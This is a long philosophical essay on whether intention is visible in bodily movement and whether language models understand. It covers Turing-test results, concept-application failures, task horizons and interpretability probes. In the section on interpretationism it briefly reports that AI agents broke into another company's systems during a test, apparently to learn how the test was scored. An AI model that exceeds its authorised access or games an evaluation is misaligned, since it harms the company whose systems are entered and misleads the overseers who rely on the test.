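But this history doesn't show that the objectifying view is false. People also once heard anger in thunder, and they were wrong. Gestures are different partly because we no longer need anger to explain thunder, whereas nobody can explain what happens at auctions without mentioning bids. Dennett's Martian, who predicted everything by calculating the movements of particles, would miss the fact that people were bidding, which everyone in the saleroom knows.

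### From "not in the description" to "not there"

The third step of the argument raises most of the difficulties, for representationalists as much as for McDowell. A scientist can also describe the nerve cells behind the woman's arm movement in physical terms, and under that description they don't mean "£500" either. If a complete physical description shows that there is no meaning in her arm, it also shows that there is none in her brain. Descartes could escape this conclusion because he thought that thinking takes place in an immaterial soul. A representationalist will say that the nerve cells have content because of their causes, their function or their place in a larger system. But the arm's movement also has causes and surroundings, so McDowell can say something similar about it.

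The step is also a bad inference in general, as Wikforss's example of sunburn shows. Someone could describe every molecule of the red skin without mentioning the sun, yet nobody thinks the sunburn is hidden behind the skin. Similarly, the woman's movement may be a bid because of facts about her or about auctions, and may still take place in full view.

This answers the argument but gives McDowell only part of what he wants. Someone looking at red skin may be unable to tell whether it is sunburn. So even if the bid takes place in full view, we still have to ask whether other people can see that it is a bid.

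### A wave, a bid and a spasm

Suppose the woman's arm goes up three times along exactly the same path. The first time she is waving to a friend, the second time she is bidding, and the third time she has a muscle spasm. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. If the path is the same in all three cases, what makes one a wave, another a bid and the third a spasm?

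Davidson's answer, from 1963, is that the movements differ in their inner causes. A desire for the vase, and a belief that raising her arm is a way to get it, caused the bid. A desire to greet her friend caused the wave, and no such reason caused the spasm. But a desire and belief can cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Similarly, the idea of spending £500 on a vase might alarm our bidder so much that her arm jerks upwards. The movement would have the right causes, but she would not have made a bid. Davidson concluded that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of saying what that way was.

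The setting is another possible answer, but only a partial one. Nobody can bid unless there is an auction, and the same movement at a roadside might hail a taxi. But all three movements could happen in the same saleroom, in response to the same words from the auctioneer. He might bring down his hammer after the wave, and the woman might even have to pay, but she could truthfully say she had only been greeting a friend.

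Elizabeth Anscombe's answer in *Intention* (1957) was that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. The bidder doesn't need to watch her arm to know what she is doing, and if someone asks why she raised it, she might say that her grandmother had a vase like that. After the spasm, she would reject the question because she didn't raise her arm, and she knows it went up only because she felt or saw it.

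Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*, and illustrated it with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in his list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the shopper did. The bidder's knowledge is like the shopper's list. This account deals well with the nervous jerk, since the bidder would find out about it the same way other people do.

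Davidson replied with the case of a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. He may not know whether he is making ten, but if he is, he is doing it intentionally. Anscombe's supporters can say that he at least knows he is writing and trying to make copies. It is hard to imagine someone bidding with no idea that she was doing anything of the kind. It is harder to say what gives a person this knowledge. Davidson could say that she has it when her reasons cause her movement in the right way, and Anscombe's supporters could say that the right way is whichever one gives her this knowledge.

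### Intention in the movement

McDowell follows Anscombe. *McDowell on action and intention #1* (2017) quotes Frederick Stoutland's outline of how she differs from Davidson. According to Stoutland, Davidson thinks we act on the world indirectly. Our beliefs and desires move our fingers, the fingers move the switch and the switch turns on the light. Anscombe thinks people who walk, eat or greet someone have a power to move their bodies directly, and that these actions are not bodily movements with further events added.

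McDowell states his own view most clearly in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action* (2011). He imagines a pedestrian on a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's account, her intention then starts to produce further intentions to move her limbs, and these cause the movements. McDowell thinks there is only one intention. It was about the future, and when the light changes it becomes an intention she is carrying out, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. She intends to cross the street and doesn't need separate intentions to move her legs. Most of us don't know what our hips and knees are doing at a given moment as we walk.

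McDowell combines this with the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's idea that a bodily action is both physical and psychological through and through, with no separate mental part. Her intention is just her crossing the street, described in a way that brings out its psychological side. McDowell says rationality can then be "in bodily activity as opposed to behind it".

His remarks about unfinished actions support this. If a bus knocks the pedestrian down halfway, it is still true that she was crossing the street, although she never reached the other side. Up to that point, her movements may have been just like those of someone who meant to stop in the middle and turn back. "She was crossing the street" therefore conveys more than any record of where her body had been, but it describes what she was doing in the road, not something happening elsewhere.

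However, it isn't always clear what it means for an intention to be "in" a movement. When someone saws through a trunk to make a tree fall, we would naturally say that the intention is outside the falling of the tree. In a footnote, McDowell wonders why only bodily movements should have intentions in them. If the person's intention is in the felling of the tree, and the felling is the same event as the falling, then the intention is in the falling too. If we accept this, a defender of inner causes may feel that "in" now means little more than "intentionally brought about".

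### Second nature

In *Mind and World*, McDowell tried to explain how an arm's going up can be a natural event and also something a person does for a reason. He agreed with many of his opponents that we can understand an event by showing that it follows from laws of nature or by showing that it was a reasonable thing to do, and that we can't reduce the second way to the first. If nature contains only what laws describe, responding to reasons seems supernatural. Philosophers who want to avoid this often put reasons in a special inner place, from which they set the body moving.

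McDowell rejected the assumption about nature instead. Children are born with the capacity to learn a language and to act for reasons, but they need an upbringing to develop it. Once they have developed it, they recognise reasons as naturally as they walk. This is what he meant by second nature. He modelled the idea on Aristotle's account of how people acquire a good character. Someone well brought up can see that a friend needs help, and sees this as a reason to help. She is using an ability that human beings normally develop, and it does not give her what McDowell called a "mysterious foothold in another realm".

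In the same way, the woman at the auction has learnt to count, to use money and to bid, and she exercises those abilities in raising her arm. Without them, her arm might rise along the same path, but McDowell says that "movements of limbs without concepts are mere happenings, not expressions of agency".

Many readers feel that McDowell doesn't explain much about how creatures made of ordinary matter can respond to reasons when he says that they learn to do so as children. He would say that he was trying to remove the argument that made this seem impossible, not to describe the process. A reader who never thought it was impossible may not need his help. That is a fair defence of what he wrote, but it doesn't answer the question of how people respond to reasons.

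### What makes understanding possible and what it is

Cognitive scientists think they have begun to answer that question. In "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), a reply to Dennett, McDowell welcomed their work but thought that it answers a different question from the philosopher's. "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", a well-known neuroscience paper from 1959, describes the eye as telling the brain things. McDowell thought this was a useful way to talk about the machinery, but that we shouldn't take it literally, because it is the frog that sees something moving, and its brain doesn't see or understand anything. An account of the machinery answers the *enabling* question of what makes it possible for the frog to see, but not the *constitutive* question of what seeing is.

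Likewise, damage to certain parts of the brain can leave a person unable to add. This shows that our pupil needs those parts to continue the series, but he and his teacher knew what adding two was without knowing anything about the brain.

The same could once have been said about lightning. People recognised lightning for thousands of years without knowing about electricity, and someone might have insisted that electric charges only made it possible. We now think lightning *is* an electrical discharge. So how could McDowell know in advance that brain scientists will never tell us what understanding is?

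He would point out that when we explain that the pupil wrote 12 because he was adding two, we also show that 12 was the right answer, whereas explaining a flash of lightning doesn't involve showing that it was correct. This is Kripke's point about what someone should answer, and it is a good reason to doubt that an account of the brain could ever replace talk of understanding. But it doesn't show what was missing when the other pupil wrote down his friend's whisper, since his answer was also right. What he lacked seems to depend on what produced the answer, and a brain scientist might be able to tell us that. Facts about the machinery can therefore affect what a person is doing, as well as make it possible.

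### Hornsby and Merleau-Ponty on behaviour

Jennifer Hornsby, a British philosopher whose views are close to McDowell's, has argued that both functionalists and behaviourists fail to distinguish action from mere movement. In "Physicalist Thinking and Conceptions of Behaviour" (1986), she applied this point to theories that define mental states by the behaviour they cause. A functionalist may say that Ruth's belief about the rain helps to make her take her umbrella. This is plausible, but taking an umbrella is already something that people do for reasons. If we leave her mind out by describing only how her limbs move, we no longer know of any connection between the belief and the behaviour, because the belief doesn't determine which path her hand takes.

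Functionalists can answer that Ruth also has beliefs about where the umbrella is, and that her brain works out how to reach it. Together these could determine the path. Hornsby would say that the last part concerns Ruth's brain and muscles, which our ordinary knowledge of beliefs doesn't cover. She may be right, but this need not trouble a functionalist who expects scientists to supply the details.

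The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had attacked the same idea of behaviour in the 1940s. He denied that behaviour is either a chain of mechanical reflexes or the outward effect of thoughts. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) he wrote that we read anger in an angry gesture, and don't think of it as a psychological fact behind the gesture. He remarked that a baby of fifteen months will open its mouth if he playfully takes one of its fingers between his teeth and pretends to bite. The baby has hardly seen its own face in a mirror, so it can't be reasoning from a likeness between his face and its own, as Mill supposed.

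Merleau-Ponty also used the case of Schneider, a German soldier with a brain injury from the First World War. Schneider could move his hand at once to the place where a mosquito had bitten him. But when a doctor asked him to point to a spot on his body, he could do it only with great effort and after preparatory movements, even though he understood the request and his muscles worked. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the body has its own way of being directed at things, which doesn't depend on thinking about them first. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one patient, and the neurologist Georg Goldenberg has since questioned whether Schneider's symptoms were what his doctors took them to be.

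### Dreyfus on skill without concepts

Merleau-Ponty and McDowell agree that other people can see meaning in what we do, but they disagree about whether that meaning involves concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Merleau-Ponty, began a long argument with McDowell about this in 2005. Dreyfus objected that someone absorbed in a skilled activity isn't exercising reason at all. As *McDowell on action and intention #1* summarises the objection, McDowell's view presupposes a detached, contemplative person, and so gets the experience of skill wrong.

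One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who could throw out runners when he had to act instantly but began to make wild throws when he had time to think about what he was doing. Dreyfus also described an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus argued that the adding should have got in the way if Kaplan had needed to reason about his moves.

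McDowell answered that people can use concepts without stopping to think. Knoblauch's throws went wrong because he began to reflect on them, but this doesn't show that his earlier throws had nothing to do with reason. He knew that he was throwing to first base and could have said why. A player of very fast chess can often say why he made a move, even if only that the position required it.

Dreyfus could reply that people make up such answers afterwards. This must sometimes be true, but a person who had no idea what check was could not have played Kaplan's games. Kaplan's success shows that he didn't need to calculate in words, and McDowell never thought he did. McDowell also accepts Anscombe's example of a cat that stalks a bird with an intention, although nobody could ask it for its reasons. So he allows that some purposeful movement doesn't involve reason in the full sense. He and Dreyfus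 disagree about whether an adult human's skilled movements are like the cat's. It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide this, since both expect the same smooth throw.

### What people see in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment using a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as living things, usually people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two.

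The students evidently found it hard to see the shapes as merely moving, which fits McDowell's claim that we don't normally start from mere movement. But the shapes had no minds, so seeing a mind in a movement doesn't show that one is there. McDowell can say that the students had only an appearance of bullying, as with the feigned groan, but a sceptic will ask why we should think we do any better with each other. Heider and Simmel did at least design the film, so they were partly responsible for any meaning the students found in it.

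### Telling what a hand is going to do

A more useful question is whether real movements differ when people's intentions differ. *DyNamic Interactive Anticipation* describes the psychologist Sverker Runeson's principle that movements reveal what causes them. If an intention helps to cause a movement, an observer should be able to detect the intention from the movement.

Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, had 17 people reach for a bottle of water, either to pour some into a small glass or to drink from it. Cameras tracked markers on each person's hand, and the researchers calculated 16 features, such as the height of the wrist, at ten points during the reach. Using only these figures, a statistical procedure correctly classified 92.3 per cent of the movements as reaching to pour or reaching to drink.

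People did much less well. The researchers had recorded 512 movements, and they showed new groups of observers videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle:

- Eighteen people watched 100 movements that were typical of their kind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.608.
- Seventeen others watched 256 movements, including less typical ones. They scored 0.531, which was no better than chance.
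- The researchers then worked out which features observers relied on. A wrist that stayed low late in the reach, for instance, made them think of pouring. They chose 100 new movements in which these features should be most helpful, and 17 more people judged 67.7 per cent of them correctly.

So the information was in the movements, but observers missed most of it unless the researchers picked out movements that suited them. Cavallo and his colleagues also mention a study by other researchers in which observers couldn't tell whether someone was about to eat an object or put it down.

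Having to choose between two answers also makes the task artificial. An observer might notice only that some wrists are higher than others, without connecting this with drinking. Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*. Twenty people watched a reach and then saw a photograph of someone drinking or pouring. They only had to say which action the photograph showed, so they could ignore the reach, yet they answered faster when the reach matched the photograph. An hour later, the same people had to guess the intention behind each reach. The amount of information about intention that each person picked up from a reach, but not the total amount it contained, predicted how much the reach had sped up or slowed down their earlier answers. Most of them relied on the height and path of the wrist, and few used the angle of the hand, which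 was also informative.

### How much depends on the circumstances

In 2024 Becchio, Pullar and colleagues, in *Kinematic coding*, proposed treating the link between intention and movement as a matter of probability, because nobody reaches for a bottle in exactly the same way twice. Bayes's rule then tells us how likely an intention is, given a movement. Suppose, with invented figures, that people keep their wrist low in 80 per cent of reaches to pour and 30 per cent of reaches to drink. If pouring and drinking are equally likely to begin with, the probability that someone with a low wrist is going to pour is:

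(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

Suppose the person is a waiter, and nine out of ten of his reaches are to pour. The same movement then makes it 96 per cent likely that he will pour. If he is a runner who has just finished a race, and only one in ten of his reaches is to pour, the likelihood is about 23 per cent. The movement is evidence in all three cases, but anyone who ignored the circumstances would often misjudge whether the person was going to pour.

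A study by a different group supports this. Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, recorded 38 pairs of people playing 300 games of rock-paper-scissors. A computer could predict a player's choice from the swing of the wrist 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. But players gained little by responding to these movements. Choices that fitted the movement cues were more common in lost games than in won ones, though the researchers could only infer from the choices whether players had picked up the cues. The best predictor of a win was a model that learned from recent wins and losses.

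### Jekyll, Hyde and the scalpel

The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod argued in 2005 that we can't learn enough about people's intentions from their movements. Their paper, *The motor theory of social cognition*, criticised the idea that we understand other people by simulating their movements in our own brains. In their example, Dr Jekyll, a surgeon, operates on a patient with a scalpel to cure him. Mr Hyde makes the same movements with the same scalpel because he enjoys causing pain. An observer who simulated the movements perfectly would learn that each man intended to cut, but not whether he meant to heal or to hurt.

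Much of this debate has been about *mirror neurons*, brain cells that researchers first found in monkeys and that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, argues that the observer already has some idea of what someone intends, and that these cells then predict the movement that will carry it out rather than detect the intention itself. Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, scanned the brains of 21 people as they watched reaches to drink or to pour, with nothing in the scene to suggest which it was. They concluded that the brain areas involved in watching actions do represent the intention. If so, the observer doesn't always need to know the circumstances first.

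Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015) took the subtitle of *Intentions in the brain*, "the unveiling of Mister Hyde", from Jacob and Jeannerod's example. But the experiments with bottles don't show that we could tell Hyde from Jekyll by his movements. Pouring and drinking require different movements once the hand has reached the bottle, so it makes sense to grasp it differently. The same is true in *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, where people moved more slowly and precisely when they were going to pass an object to someone than when they were going to put it down. Jekyll and Hyde need the same movements from start to finish, as do a woman who bids for herself and a woman who bids for a client. If Hyde's hand trembled with excitement, this might give him away, but a calmer Hyde could have the same intention.

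McDowell can accept all of this. He thinks that what we see someone doing depends on more than the path of a hand, so he doesn't need every intention to leave its own trace in the path. For the same reason, the experiments give him less support than they may seem to. They show that movements often differ where philosophers had assumed they would be the same, but not that an intention is in a movement rather than behind it. Becchio Lab, the website of the group that did much of this work, refers to understanding the "inner mental states of other people" from information that movements carry. A representationalist would describe the results in the same way and find the 92.3 per cent figure just as impressive.

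The computer needed help to find pouring among the measurements. The researchers knew which reaches were for pouring because they knew what each person was going to do with the bottle, and they needed that information to work out what distinguished the two kinds of reach. Psychologists who do this research are practising natural science, and they describe people as pouring and drinking from the start, so the first step of the argument from physics is not true of them.

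The observers' poor results don't refute McDowell either, because someone at a real table would see the empty glass, know who was thirsty and see what happened next. But if we rely so much on circumstances, an opponent can say that we infer the intention from the movement and the circumstances together. Scaliti's volunteers quickly connected the reach with drinking or pouring, without being asked to, which feels more like seeing than inferring. But people can also make inferences quickly and without noticing, so this doesn't settle the question.

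## What the conduct of language models shows

Descartes was sure that no machine would ever give a fitting answer to whatever people said to it. People now ask language models about their homework, code and illnesses, and usually get fitting answers, so philosophers can study a kind of machine Descartes thought impossible.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing. For each passage, the network gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the token that came next becomes a little more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that the resulting model can continue a text plausibly but can't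 reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of rival answers. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model's conduct includes its answers, these steps and its use of tools. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that when a model uses a tool, a program around it treats some of its output as a command, such as a database search, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

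Some critics conclude that language models only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the *redescription fallacy*, because it mistakes the training goal for a full description of what the trained model does. A pupil rewarded only for writing the right numbers may learn arithmetic as a result.

### Turing's game in practice

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people play a version of Turing's game. For five minutes, each judge exchanged typed messages with another person and with a computer program at the same time, and then had to say which was the person. One of the programs was ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, which served as a baseline. The researchers told some of the language models only that they were taking part in a Turing test. They gave others a persona to play, that of an introverted young person who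 knew a lot about internet culture and slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results:

| System | Judges who took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Judges would score 50 per cent by guessing. When GPT-4.5 played the persona, they scored much lower, picking the program over the real person as the human almost three times in four.

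Newer models have since replaced all of these. The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), also covers a longer test with GPT-5. Dolan reports that 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five, and that judges still took GPT-5 for the person 59 per cent of the time. ELIZA's figure fell to 17 per cent.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected it to fail because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from formal Finnish. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right at the end, sixteen were wrong and three couldn't decide. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), this gives (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03. With so few games, the true figure could be as high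 as a third, so the judges may have had some ability that the experiment was too small to detect.

The Finnish researchers gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received, and the model wrote its own instructions instead of using a persona written by the researchers. After the American tests, Bergen had suggested that models can seem human but may not be able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result counts against this, at least for the newer model.

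Speech has been harder to imitate than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the most successful system passed for a human speaker of English 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. But Turing had his players type so that their voices wouldn't affect the judgement.

These win rates are weak evidence about understanding. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with its slang-using persona as without it, but the persona did not double its understanding, since the network was the same. Judges mostly made small talk, and tended to treat spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In Finland, judges who relied on language style were wrong more often than right. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

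People can also understand without passing. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority, though they obviously understood Finnish. Block's version of the test avoids this problem because it requires only sensible replies to whatever anyone types. By that standard, what matters is that GPT-5 kept up a sensible conversation for fifteen minutes, regardless of who the judges thought they were talking to.

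### Defining a concept and using it

A pupil who can explain what a rhyme is can usually produce one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that language models often can't apply a concept they can explain. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when the researchers gave it a poem with a word missing, it chose a word that didn't rhyme with the one it was supposed to match. When they asked whether the two words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't.

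The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, their error scores were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them, where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than chance. The name "potemkin" comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

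Knowing a definition isn't enough for understanding, and Wittgenstein made the same point about formulas. Teachers can still learn a lot about what a student understands from a few questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people is a fair test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways.

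All seven models are now out of date, so these rates don't show how often the models of 2026 make such mistakes. A study with somewhat newer models found a different kind of unevenness. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models, including GPT-5, with 313 people in four languages. Two of their examples were:

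- Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50." The lawn has not been mowed. Did Paul get €50?
- Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." John is not hungry. Is there pizza in the oven?

In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. When *p* is false, *q* could be true or false. So if Mary says that Paul will be paid if he mows the lawn, and that there is pizza if John is hungry, a logician would say we can't tell whether Paul will be paid if he doesn't mow it, or whether there is pizza if John isn't hungry. But people usually take Mary to mean that Paul will be paid only if he mows the lawn, and that the pizza is there whether John is hungry or not. Some of the models followed the logic perfectly but missed what Mary meant. Others interpreted every sentence in the same way.

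The logical models may have understood as much as the others, since their answers would get full marks in a logic exam. But someone in a kitchen who heard Mary's remark and still wondered whether there was any pizza would have misunderstood her. The 25 models included some small and old ones, so language models as a group may look worse here than the best of them are.

A mistake can also have a different cause from the one it suggests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could say that this person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often gave the same answer, although the person could now see the popcorn. Ullman doubted that such models understood beliefs at all. But other researchers found that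 many of the mistakes disappeared if the story said that people can see through a transparent bag. The model may have known enough about beliefs but failed to work out that the person could see the popcorn.

### Work that takes hours

Short questions don't test much of what Ryle meant by skill, such as noticing that a plan isn't working and trying something else. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how well models do longer work by their *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not say how much longer the horizon was, because its tasks are too short to measure longer ones reliably.

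To finish a job of this length, a model has to use the results of each step in the next and recover when something goes wrong. Doing so is better evidence of a many-track disposition than giving any number of definitions. But a horizon is an average over the tasks METR chose, and a model that completes half of the long ones may fail at something a child finds easy.

### Learning from what people wrote

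In 2023, while discussing whether a machine could have feelings, the animal researcher Kristin Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch raised a worry about evidence from behaviour, the *gaming problem*. When a crab guards an injured claw, biologists may take this as a sign of pain, and the crab can't have learnt what biologists look for. A language model has learnt from a huge number of descriptions of pain, and from discussions of what would convince people that a machine felt it. If it says something convincing, that may show only that its training text contained those words.

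Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober made a similar argument about mimicry in 2024. Birds avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul, and viceroy butterflies because they look like monarchs. If viceroys have that colouring because it fools birds, the colouring is poor evidence of how they taste. Likewise, if a model produces sentences like ours because its developers trained it to, those sentences are weaker evidence of a mind than another person's would be.

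Both arguments were about consciousness, but we can apply them to understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent. A high score is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who do well have usually gained the knowledge and abilities that lawyers need. The same score might not be good evidence that GPT-4 understands the law. The paper also mentions Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

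A good answer can be weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a student. Suppose, with invented figures, that students who understand a legal point answer a question about it well 90 per cent of the time, and students who don't do so 10 per cent of the time. A good answer is then nine times as likely from a student who understands. But a model that didn't understand the point might answer well 60 per cent of the time, because its training text contained many similar answers. If a model that did understand it answered well 90 per cent of the time, a good answer would be only one and a half times as likely from that model. To get better evidence, an examiner would have to ask questions that nobody had written about.

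The gaming and mimicry arguments therefore concern our grounds for ascribing understanding, not what understanding is. They don't even show that the mimic lacks understanding. In 1991 the biologists David Ritland and Lincoln Brower reported that birds find viceroys about as unpleasant to eat as monarchs. So a bird that judged viceroys unpleasant by their colouring was right, although the colouring was poor evidence.

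These arguments matter even to behaviourists, who care only about conduct. They hold that understanding is a disposition, and a few answers are only a sample of what a model would do. If the questions are close to the training text, that sample may make the model seem to understand more than it does. Davidson made meaning depend partly on a speaker's past, so on his view a model's training would help determine whether it understands, as well as affecting how good its answers are as evidence.

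### Opposite verdicts on the same result

Chen and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account. On *ability-based* accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do. On *model-based* accounts, it consists in what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how things work. ("Model" here means a representation, not a language model.)

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements. EQUATION works out the distance from a law of physics:

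*d* = ½*gt*²

Here *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so the object should fall 19.6 metres in two seconds. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects the real measurements in the table. In one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent.

In a thought experiment, two scientists agree on all these facts. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks the scores are only evidence of something inside, and concludes that EQUATION understands them better because it contains the relation between time and distance. Another test wouldn't settle their disagreement unless they first agreed on what a test can show.

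But Dr Benchmark doesn't have to prefer LOOK-UP. If somebody asks about two and a half seconds and the table has no entry for that, LOOK-UP gives no answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability that must extend to new cases can also prefer EQUATION, as Ryle would have. The two accounts conflict only if both programs would do equally well in every case, as with Block's machine and a person. Actual language models are not tables of this sort, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

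Model-based accounts can be more lenient about language models than ability-based ones. On an ability-based account, GPT-4o didn't properly understand ABAB rhymes, because it couldn't write one. On a model-based account, it may have represented the rhyme scheme correctly but failed to use the representation when it filled the gap. It correctly identified its own mistake, which suggests that it did have the representation, although only examining its inner workings could confirm this. Chen and colleagues see the difficulty with counting such a representation as understanding, since we would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if he kept misapplying it, even if scientists found the law encoded in his brain.

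They don't choose between the accounts, but suggest that performance may matter most if we want a tool, and inner workings if we want to learn about intelligence. This is sensible advice about what to study, but two people who want the same thing from a language model can still disagree about whether it understands them.

### What a behaviourist should conclude

A behaviourist should accept that language models understand many things. If a model can do the varied things that Ryle would expect of a pupil who understands a series, it meets his standard. The standard applies to one subject at a time, so a behaviourist can say that GPT-4o understood arithmetic better than rhyme. It would be inconsistent to deny that a model that meets the standard understands a subject merely because it is a machine.

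A model's dispositions are harder to determine. A behaviourist can explain a failure by saying that something masked the ability, as fear of the headmaster might mask a pupil's, while a critic can put a success down to repeated training text. Both need independent reasons for these explanations, or no conduct could count for or against understanding. In the transparent bag puzzle, adding a sentence about what people can see removed many of the mistakes, which gives the behaviourist a reason to say the ability was masked. Similarly, if a model solves a puzzle but fails when only the names are changed, the critic has a good reason to doubt the success.

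### What an interpretationist should conclude

For an interpretationist, the question is whether ascribing beliefs and desires to a language model helps us predict what it does. It often does when the model is working with tools. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The investigators meant this intentional explanation seriously, and the two motives would lead us to expect different behaviour next time.

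Describing a model as producing likely text, which sceptics may say is enough, doesn't help us predict an answer unless we know which text is likely. The easiest way to find out is usually to ask what somebody who knew the subject would write, so the plain description is not enough for a model, though it was for the thermostat. The sceptic could reply that we are then relying on the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. This is plausible when a model repeats a proverb, but less so when it spends hours repairing a program that nobody has repaired before.

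The interpretationist also has to look at a model's conduct as a whole. During the Turing test, GPT-4.5 presented itself as a young person, and its messages, taken alone, make most sense if we ascribe a young person's beliefs to it. Someone who has also read its instructions will say that it was playing a part. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, but lying requires believing something other than what one says. To find out what GPT-4.5 believed, we would have to see how it behaved when it wasn't playing a part.

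Sometimes we may find no stable belief in a model. Millière and Buckner report that models' answers can change with the wording of a question, which some philosophers take as a reason to doubt that models have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's treatment of Geraldine, who half believed that her son smoked marijuana, suggests that a model might partly believe something. GPT-4o gave the right definition, chose a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised that the word was wrong. An interpretationist can describe all three responses, and predict similar mistakes, without insisting that GPT-4o either knew or didn't know what would rhyme.

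## What has been found inside language models

GPT-4o may have represented the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly even when it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asking it more questions may never settle whether it did, but researchers can also look inside a language model. Nobody can record every cell in a pupil's brain, but anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. Researchers call this field *mechanistic interpretability*.

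### Reading information out of a network

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, one for each unit in the layer. To find out whether these numbers carry information about something, researchers train a *probe*, a second, much simpler network that receives only the activations. In Yetman's example, a probe is trained to predict whether a translation model's input was in English or French. If it learns to predict this correctly on new text, the activations contain information about the input's language.

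The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = **w** · **x** + *b*

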